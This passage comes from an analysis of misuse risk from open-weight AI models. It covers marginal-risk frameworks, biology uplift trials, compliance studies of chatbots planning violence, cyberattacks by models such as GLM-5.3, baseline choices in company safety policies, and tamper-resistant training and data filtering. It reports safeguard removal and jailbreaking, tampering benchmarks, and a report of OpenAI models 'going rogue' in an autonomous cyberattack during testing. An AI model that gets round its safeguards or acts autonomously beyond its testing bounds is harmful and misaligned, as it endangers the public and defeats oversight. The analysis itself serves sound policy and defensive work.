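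A customer of such a service gives up some control, because the host chooses the variant and can monitor requests. Whether this prevents misuse depends on the host. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, the safeguards then in place still allowed the attacks. Some operators, such as those behind the 52 websites that Lin and colleagues found, host models without safeguards.

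Someone who wants full control of a very large model can rent a server for a few days and load a copy with its safeguards removed. This takes more skill and money than using a hosted service. That keeps out most opportunistic actors, but a group with modest funds and one competent engineer could do it.

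## How much does a lagging open model add to what people can already do?

A stripped open model helps someone only if it does more for them than what they already had. Supporters of the small-uplift objection make their strongest case when they concede that people can strip any open model, that nobody can recall the copies and that determined actors will find the best one. They argue that the same actors could already search the web, read textbooks, ask experts, run existing hacking software or trick a closed model into helping. If those substitutes are good, the stripped model adds little. Even if they are poor, the actors may still be held back by something no model can provide, such as practical skill or materials.

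The objection claims both that AI adds little to what people could do without it and that open models add little to what closed ones already provide. The same evidence can support one claim and undermine the other. If ordinary chatbots readily help with a crime, an open model without safeguards may add little to the help they already give, but AI as a whole may have added a lot.

### The marginal-risk framework

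Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the objection systematically in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Most of the 25 team members were academics, but some worked for organisations that publish open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They proposed a six-step framework for assessing how much open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search, and applied it to two kinds of misuse.

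| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individual hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated testing tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
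| Describe existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Several real incidents, with models that users can tune to a particular person |
| Ask how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, though sites can remove models built for this purpose |
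| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from open models as low for finding software flaws and considerable for non-consensual intimate images. Making these images required little AI capability, since many of the models could run on a phone or a laptop. Better closed image models made no difference to the victims, because the open ones were already good enough to cause harm.

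They commented more briefly on other kinds of misuse. Email filters already catch phishing messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Facts about dangerous pathogens were already online, and two earlier studies had found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, however, might overwhelm the police.

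Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and judged the risk analysis in six of them incomplete. They said only that those studies failed to demonstrate an added risk, not that the risk was small. Citing the framework as proof that open models are safe therefore goes further than Kapoor and colleagues did.

Their low rating for software flaws also depended on the assumption that better models would not tip the balance sharply towards attackers. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox in 2026 are a good reason to repeat the assessment instead of relying on a result from February 2024.

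### What an actor could use instead

Search engines and textbooks make facts easy to find but leave the reader to work out how to apply them. An expert can answer follow-up questions and spot mistakes, but an attacker has to find one who is willing to help and won't report them to the police. Existing hacking software is reliable for the tasks it was built for, and people with the skill to use it can already do a lot without a model. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation with traditional techniques. Such a team would mainly gain speed from a new model, while less skilled people could gain more.

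The closest substitute for an open model without safeguards is a closed one that fails to refuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten leading chatbot platforms by posing as users planning violence. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Meta AI helped in 97% and Perplexity in 100%. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, Meta, Google and OpenAI said they had since made changes. Some of the help, such as the campus maps ChatGPT offered, could be found just as easily with a search engine, so the compliance rates exaggerate how much the chatbots added.

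Saxe expects attackers to avoid relying on closed models because developers monitor how those models are used. He thinks an open model can suit attackers better once they have removed its safeguards and trained it further. Some attackers use closed models anyway. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompts that Cisco's security team, Talos, collected from attackers' own machines, which ran tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. The analysis covered only cloud-based AI, so it can't show how many attackers prefer open models.

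A cautious attacker might choose a weaker open model just for privacy. The earlier formula for uplift omits this benefit because it compares only what the tools can do.

### Trials in biology

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, withhold it from others and compare how well they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind for hands-on laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

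The tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants learned to use a pipette, then tried to grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. Their only instructions were the goal and safety training, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the rate or cut it by three quarters.

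AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on this task. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.3, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of novices completed all three without AI, that would mean about two more successes per 100 novices, with a range from two fewer to nine more.

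The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Better models might get the sequences right, but video may still be the easier way to learn a manual technique.

The closed models in the trial ran without their safety filters, so the results give a rough idea of what novices could do with an open model that had its safeguards removed and was as capable as the best closed models of mid-2025. With a lag of several months, open models would have reached that level around the start of 2026.

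*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on written and computer-based tasks. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task each, either with AI or without. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

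On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also did better than experts without it. This result is less alarming because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. But Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices evidently weren't getting everything they could from the models, so uplift could grow as users gain experience, even if the models stay the same.

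Participants mainly used closed models, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards. A lagging open model may therefore add little to closed models for written tasks. But people with AI did much better than people with only a search engine, which is strong evidence against the claim that AI itself adds little.

The two trials used different people, tasks and measures, so their ratios aren't directly comparable. Still, the trials suggest that good written answers do not easily translate into success in the lab. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) identifies the interaction between AI, people and equipment as a likely point of failure.

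Smaller trials give mixed results. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the uplift ratio in one trial was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. If those figures are right, a weaker model can still help considerably, but the figures are descriptive and reported without a statistical test. Two laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants, were too small to be conclusive. One found no evidence of uplift and the other a trend in favour of AI.

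Evidence about people is more limited in cybersecurity. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) centres on the researcher's own use of an AI hacking tool on competition puzzles. The researcher had worked as a systems engineer but had never hacked anything, and solved four of five challenges in a comparison with human competitors. No similar person attempted the challenges without AI, so the result doesn't show how much the tool helped.

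Cyber tests that let a model work alone partly fill this gap. If a model can carry out an attack by itself, the user's skill matters less, and the model's score is a better guide to what a novice could do with it. Biology is different because somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

### Comparing answers with a web search

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* tested the search-engine argument in 2026 with a pilot benchmark of 27 models, 23 open and four closed. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses to questions about preparing terrorist activity. It asked each question in three versions, which stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose or claimed to be for research. Around a third of the responses gave usable help. Models complied 42% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher and 17% of the time when the user admitted to wanting to cause harm.

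To estimate what the models added, the testers used automated web searches to compile what a competent person could have found in a similar time, then compared this with the models' answers. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

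This is better evidence of uplift than a refusal rate, but a model had to beat the search on only one question to be counted. If a model answered 30 such questions and had a 3% chance of beating the search on each, it would have a 60% chance of being among the 15. The count shows that models sometimes add something to a search, but it doesn't measure how often.

Two models in the pilot were public copies whose safeguards other people had removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, while the models as a group fully refused 57%. These figures don't measure whether the two models' answers were correct or better than what a web search would find.

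The pilot has other limits. Tech Against Terrorism designed, funded and graded it, and covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on its list. The testers asked each question once, without follow-ups or tricks, so a patient user would probably get more help from the models that still had safeguards. The pilot also didn't test whether people could use the answers, and the biology trials suggest that many would struggle to.

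The pilot also found that whether a model's weights were public did not predict how safe it was as released. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open Falcon3 ranked safest. So an attacker may not need an open model to get help, at least until the developers of closed models improve their safeguards.

### Would terrorists use it?

Sceptics argue that AI can help terrorists write and translate propaganda and research targets more efficiently, but that there is little evidence it makes new kinds of attack possible. Terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. In the 1970s, for instance, the Provisional IRA built bombs with timers made to remind drivers when their parking would expire. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological weapons without demonstrating a serious capability to use them. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative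 and Its Limits* criticises the tendency to portray violent extremists as quick and skilled adopters of new technology.

One reply is that terrorists like tools that are cheap, easy to use and private, as small stripped models are. The largest models, however, are expensive and difficult to run, so this reply applies only when the same model is both good enough to help with a serious attack and simple enough for the group to run.

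Saving an attacker time can also be dangerous. If AI shortens a month of research to a few days, a lone attacker may continue with a plan he would otherwise have abandoned. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that participants with AI got further through their tasks, although no more of them finished. That partial progress could be enough for an attack that requires only the early steps.

### Lambert's second thoughts about cyber risk

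Nathan Lambert, who writes in favour of open models, argued in early October 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He based this on the lack of serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached the level of Mythos Preview. He expected such a leak to increase attacks without causing a sudden jump in risk. He had been less confident in April, when he wrote in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that an open model at the level of Mythos was a more nuanced case than earlier scares.

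Then, in what some people called "Black October", researchers disclosed many critical flaws in widely used software, and reports of hacking increased. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change that the whole software industry would have to make. He still saw a difference between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

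Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To exploit the Firefox flaw that GLM-5.3 found, a criminal would still need to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. This is a fair point about how much damage to expect, but neither task is difficult for an experienced criminal.

His argument about an April leak is weaker, because defenders had several months to prepare before GLM-5.3 came out. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An April leak would have given attackers the same tool before defenders could do much of this work. If GLM-5.3 has caused little damage, the capability lag may be part of the reason. But Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the early-access programme. Finding vulnerabilities also helps only if someone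 fixes them.

The events of October don't prove Lambert wrong either. Defenders disclose flaws to get them fixed, so a surge in disclosures may mean they are doing their job. The surge also doesn't show whether any attacker used an open model. Even on Lambert's account, though, open models with these abilities add some risk, and the disagreement is about how much.

### Which recorded attacks used open models?

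The most clearly documented harm from open models is still the sexual images of real people that Kapoor and colleagues described in 2024. The models made a practical difference because once someone had tuned one to a particular person, even people without much skill could use it. The developer of a closed model could have enforced rules against this.

Most recorded cases of violence and hacking in which the AI model was identified involve closed models. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooting that the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the local police, but the company didn't do so. Monitoring a closed model therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a warning.

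By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, and these were linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases are evidence that attackers used AI, but not that it added to what they could do, because they might have done the same without it.

AI has also done much of the work in some recent cyberattacks. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) covers the misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system, reported by Google, that exploited flaws without human input after the software's makers had released fixes. This makes the Firefox experiment look more realistic, but it is evidence about open models only if the system used one.

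*China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to contain an autonomous cyberattack by closed OpenAI models. The attack was a testing accident, so we can learn little about criminals from it, but it supports the argument that defenders benefit from open models.

The evidence that people with bad intentions choose open models is limited to cases such as the hacking services built on GPT-J-6B and the unverified claim by a member of a pro-ISIS chat room. This evidence does not yet include a well-documented case of hacking or terrorism in which an open model made the decisive difference.

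The record is biased towards closed models, though, because their developers can find misuse in their logs and report it. Investigators can see the damage from an attack without knowing which tool the attacker used. So a long period without an unusual rise in serious attacks would be better evidence for the objection than the lack of reported cases involving an open model.

### Where a small gain is enough

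The size of the uplift can be misleading when an attack requires a minimum level of capability. Suppose that level is 50 on the scale used earlier. A model that raises someone from 45 to 52 adds only seven points but makes the attack possible, while one that raises someone from 10 to 40 adds 30 points and does not. If T is the threshold, a variant makes the difference for actor j when

b_j < T ≤ e

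where e is the effective misuse capability of the best variant within the actor's reach. The ability of the best closed model matters only if the actor can get it to help, in which case it forms part of b_j.

The objection that a lagging open model adds little fails for sexual images of real people, because small open models have been able to make them for years. It is more convincing for simple acts of violence. People could already find maps and buy weapons without AI, so a model that repeats public information adds little, although it might still encourage someone to act.

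In cybersecurity, how much a lagging open model adds depends on the target and the attacker. Barry estimates that open models trail by six to seven months, yet GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox releases that Ament and colleagues gave it. Blanco reports that each attack took between 12 and 48 hours. The same approach failed against Chrome despite about $100,000 of spending. On 27 October, Mozilla fixed the flaw that let the attacks escape Firefox's protections, but the model could be used to look for new flaws in later releases.

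A skilled group could already have turned published fixes into attacks, so GLM-5.3 would mainly save it time. A criminal with $1,000 and modest skills probably could not, so even a model well behind the frontier could give them a new ability. A closed model is a less reliable substitute for this criminal, because the simple tricks that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude in Anthropic's tests.

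More complicated attacks are still difficult for open models. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. The objection is therefore stronger for well-defended networks than for software with a known flaw that users haven't yet fixed.

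The best laboratory evidence on biological attacks supports the objection for novices using mid-2025 models. It doesn't establish the same for people who already have laboratory skills, such as the radicalised researcher in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues found a large effect on written tasks, so such people are worth testing too.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is also more than a year old, and the best open models have improved since then. A wrong DNA sequence that stopped a participant in 2025 might not stop someone with a newer model. A small effect in that trial is therefore weak evidence that an open model released at the end of 2026 would add little, even if it trails the best closed model by as much as earlier open models did.

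## Should a new release be compared with the world before AI or with rival models?

Judging open models by their most capable safeguard-free variants leads naturally to comparing them with one another. A determined actor picks the best such variant available, so a new release helps that person only if its variant is better than those already public. Companies often compare a model with a world without modern AI instead, which can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same release.

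### When a release raises the maximum

Let M be the effective misuse capability of the best stripped model already public, and let e_new be the capability of the new release after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it for harm. The release raises the maximum by

max(0, e_new − M)

In the earlier example of a thousand variants, M was 70. A new release that would reach 60 with its safeguards removed leaves M unchanged, while one that would reach 78 raises it by 8 points. The stronger release accounts for the whole increase, even if a dozen weaker models come out in the same month.

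M differs between people. A model with a capability of 45 that runs on a laptop doesn't change an overall maximum of 70, but it raises M by 5 points for someone whose computer could previously run only variants up to 40. M also differs between subjects, so a release can trail existing models in hacking and lead them in biology. Attackers can also combine models. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) say that using two risky models together probably brings some extra benefit.

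Measuring M requires worst-case tests of other companies' models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss for harm but did not do the same to rival models, so its comparison was more likely to overstate the risk gpt-oss added than to understate it. A developer who trained only the rival models this way could release a model that exceeds M without noticing.

The comparison also depends on which rivals are chosen. Tse and colleagues base their checks on how a model compares with the best closed models. Open releases that exceed the closed frontier get the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while those that only match it get standardised tests. But an open model can trail the closed frontier and still be the most capable model whose safeguards anyone can remove. Kimi K3 was in that position on hacking tests when its weights were released. For determined actors, the comparison with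 other models stripped of their safeguards is more relevant, unless they can reliably trick closed models into helping.

### Two baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, names the two comparisons. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

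Suppose a person can score 26 without AI and 46 with the best stripped model already public, and would score 50 with a new release. The 24-point gain over the pre-AI baseline measures how much AI as a whole now helps that person. The 4-point gain over the post-AI baseline measures how much publishing the release would add. A government planning its defences needs the first figure, while a developer deciding whether to publish needs both.

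Neither baseline is precise. The best models of 2023 included GPT-4, so a baseline that allows them isn't a world without AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also raises the question of whether a company's baseline should include its own existing models or only those of its competitors. If it includes the company's own, each release makes the next one look safer. The same paper recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

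### How small increases add up

The post-AI baseline rises with every record-setting release. Suppose people start at 26 points and a rule permits any release that scores no more than 5 points above the best model already public.

| Release | Capability when stripped | Rise over the previous best | Rise over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 34 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 38 | 4 | 12 |
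| 4 | 42 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 46 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 50 | 4 | 24 |

Every release passes, yet together they add 24 points, almost five times the limit. If an attack requires a capability of 45, release 5 makes it possible, but that release's increase of 4 looks no different from the others. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk in this way.

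Developers can also get around the rule by releasing in small steps. A model that goes straight from 26 to 34 adds 8 points and fails, but the developer could publish a version at 30 and the full model a week later, and both would pass because each adds only 4 points.

Having more developers doesn't necessarily make the maximum rise faster. If the maximum is 26 and six companies each publish a model at 30, it rises by only 4. It would rise by 24 if each company's model were 4 higher than the one before.

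Some real increases are also large enough for a per-release limit to catch. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 beat the previous best open-weight score by 8 points, and GLM-5.3 then beat Kimi K3 by 22, according to Z.ai's own figures. A limit of 10 points per release would have allowed Kimi K3 and stopped GLM-5.3.

Holding the baseline at 26 prevents the accumulation but makes the rule too strict. With a limit of 5 points, only release 1 passes. The rule would also block a model at 40 after one at 50 was already public, even though the weaker model would give most determined actors nothing new.

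### What company policies allow

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. Williams and colleagues examined a narrower practice, in which a company can relax its safeguards because a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, which mentions only "publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other models.

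Several of these policies have changed since. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI has two documents, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Meta's entry in the table uses the February 2025 wording that Williams and colleagues quote, which Meta may have revised.

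| Company | Baseline for calling a model dangerous | Effect of a riskier rival model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For known biological and chemical threats, the tools of 2021 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards under three conditions |
| Anthropic | For novel biological and chemical weapons, a world with only the best models of 2023 | Anthropic may argue that its own share of the risk is small, but must then disclose more |
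| Google | For misuse, a world without generative AI | Google may count it as a reason to accept the remaining risk |
| Meta | A world without this particular model | A model is not critical if the harm would happen without it |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all decide whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with the world at an earlier time, then take rivals into account when deciding how to respond. This division is sensible in principle, but the policies differ in how easily a company can use a rival to justify doing less.

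OpenAI can adjust its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released such a model, judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began replacing the framework in August, after finding that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability.

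Google sets no such conditions when it discusses rival models. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It also allows weaker protection of a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

Anthropic has changed its approach the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The May 2025 version of its policy, which Williams and colleagues quote, already allowed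 it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, although Anthropic describes its previous policy as taking no account of what rivals did.

The new policy does make the argument harder to use quietly. If Anthropic concludes that AI risk across the industry is high and relies partly on its own small share to justify going ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to secure regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve. Anthropic also commits to delaying its own work if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. The delay would last until Anthropic matches them.

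### When an open model becomes the excuse

The rival that triggers one of these clauses could well be an open-weight model. Williams and colleagues point out that a company seldom knows enough about a competitor's closed model to be sure that the model has weaker safeguards. An open model is easier to judge because anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and test it.

It is harder to show that relaxing safeguards on other models would leave the total risk unchanged. Attackers may not know that the open model is good enough, or may find it difficult to run. If a company then weakens the safeguards on a popular closed model, opportunistic attackers who would never have switched to the open one get better help, even though the most capable safeguard-free variant is unchanged.

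The argument works better when applied to protecting weights from theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues think the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI permits comparisons with open models for this purpose, but they find it less clear whether the code permits them for other safeguards.

### Is it an excuse that others are doing the same?

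Critics also reject comparisons with rivals on moral grounds. If a laboratory handled viruses so carelessly that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, they argue, the existence of an equally careless laboratory wouldn't make this acceptable. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

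The laboratory analogy fits accidents better than deliberate misuse. Two careless laboratories together have nearly a 2% chance a month of causing a pandemic, because each can cause one on its own. Harm from chatbots' bad medical advice likewise grows with the number of people who use unsafe chatbots. But a second model stripped of its safeguards gives a determined actor nothing new if it is no better than the first. Williams and colleagues note a similar distinction in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already study may add relatively little risk. Those laboratories, however, work under strict regulation that AI developers don't face.

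A harder case is harm that several developers make possible together. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause his cancer. Each owner can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some places would hold every owner liable. Two developers who publish equally dangerous models in the same week are in a similar position. If the previous maximum was 40 and both models reach 50, removing either one leaves the maximum at 50, so each developer can claim to have added nothing even though together they raised it by 10 points.

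This way of reasoning gives developers the least reason to hold back when a dangerous release is most likely. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of publishing a model above some danger threshold. The chance that at least one will is 99.2%. If one developer holds back, the chance is still 96%, so its restraint seems to achieve almost nothing. If all three hold back, the chance is zero. If each had a 10% chance instead, one developer holding back would cut the total from 27% to 19%, a much larger proportional reduction.

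Critics call marginal reasoning anti-cooperative because each developer treats the others' behaviour as fixed when they could all agree to stop. The problem is worse if companies count models that don't exist yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to. Williams and colleagues add that a single developer that abandons safeguards could set the standard for the rest.

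### What holding back can still change

The main argument for comparing a new release with rival models is that withholding it can't undo what is already public. Once a model stripped of its safeguards is in circulation, withholding another that would be equally capable without safeguards gives up the new model's benefits without making determined actors less capable. This argument is strong in the case of open-weight models because nobody can recall the earlier copies.

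But the same permanence is a reason to be careful about releasing an open model that sets a new maximum, because that maximum stays in the baseline for every later decision. By contrast, if a closed rival tightens its safeguards, the post-AI baseline may fall, and companies that had relaxed theirs can be asked to tighten them again.

The reply is also much weaker when the rival's model is expected but not yet released. The prediction may be wrong, and even if it is right, waiting gives defenders more time. A developer that holds back might also persuade others to do the same, or make it easier for governments to require them to. We don't know how often this would happen, and a competitor trying to catch up may see the delay only as a chance to gain ground.

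### Reporting both baselines or capping the total

The simplest remedy is to report both figures. The developer of release 6 would have to disclose that its model adds 4 points over the best model already public and 24 points over having no AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which baseline they use, and that they prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

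Reporting both figures would show the accumulated risk and take little extra work for a developer who already had them. The pre-AI figure is harder to get because few developers could run a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues for every release.

A cap on the cumulative rise could stop a developer from publishing, which disclosure does not do. With a cap of 15 points above the starting level of 26, releases 1 to 3 pass, but release 4 fails at 42 even though it adds only 4 points. Other developers could still publish models up to 41.

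Somebody would have to set the cap, and governments have not yet agreed on how much AI risk is tolerable, as Khlaaf and Myers West observe (*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, 2025). The cap would also penalize the developer of release 4 for increases in risk that others had caused. Companies would then have a reason to release models early, before their rivals used up the increase the cap allows.

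Nuclear regulation is a precedent for setting numerical limits, but an imperfect one for this limit. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* cites the American benchmark for reactor core damage, a frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The benchmark applies to each reactor rather than to the whole industry, so a hundred reactors exactly at the limit would together have about a 1% chance of core damage each year. It is also a probability, unlike a capability score, and a regulator can shut down a reactor that exceeds it.

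Once a developer outside the scheme publishes a model at 50, limiting everyone else to 41 no longer keeps the maximum below 50. The regulator would then have to ask what the next release adds to 50, which is again the post-AI comparison.

A more modest option is to limit how fast the maximum rises. Google does something similar when deciding whether to reassess its own models. It compares an updated version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with the previous update, so small improvements can add up and trigger a new assessment. A regulator could compare each open release with the best stripped model of a year earlier. If the six releases were due two months apart and the limit was 10 points above that model, releases 1 and 2 would pass. Release 3, at 38, would have to wait until a year after release 1, when the reference level rose from 26 to 30. The maximum could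 still rise indefinitely, but defenders would have more time to prepare for each increase, provided developers everywhere followed the rule.

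## What can a developer do before release to limit the worst variant?

A limit on the worst variant's capability works only if developers can stay below it. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, try to make the refusals harder to remove, leave dangerous material out of the training data, grant access in stages, or keep the weights private. Some of these measures make the worst variant less capable, and others only improve the behaviour of the typical copy.

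In the earlier formula, e = c(1 − s), refusal training raises s, but anyone who removes the refusals brings e back up to c. Filtering the training data lowers c, so the model is less capable even without its safeguards.

| Measure | Effect on opportunistic misuse | Effect on the worst variant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Reduces it | Almost none | Skilled people can remove refusals |
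| Tamper-resistant training | Reduces it | Raises the cost of making one | Most defences fail when outsiders test them |
| Filtering training data | Reduces it in the filtered subject | Makes it less capable in that subject | Others can supply the missing knowledge |
| Staged access | Delays it | Delays it | Ends when the weights are public |
| Keeping the weights private | Prevents some of it | Keeps it from improving | Works only until a rival publishes |

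### Refusals and tamper-resistant training

Better refusals reduce harms that depend on volume, such as scams and crude fake images, but do little against a determined actor, who will find or make a copy without the safeguards.

Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards survive later changes to the weights. Some methods strengthen refusals, while others, called unlearning, try to suppress knowledge the model already has. These methods have a poor record. Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands of examples of hostile training. Other teams have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most, where each step is one small update to the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

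Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters, including five versions of a Llama model with published defences. They counted an attempt only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Every model was vulnerable to at least one kind of tampering, with harmfulness scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmfulness score reflects how fully and convincingly a model answers, not whether the answer is right.

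A defence that only makes tampering harder may stop people who work alone, but not a skilled team that then publishes the modified model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of filtering. The team, from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and others on data without text on dual-use biology. They used fairly harmless scientific material as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

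Researchers compiled a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject they wanted to filter out. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained two or more of the terms. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final phase, and about half were kept. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

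The filtered models had far less knowledge of the target subject. They did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without the alternatives. The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

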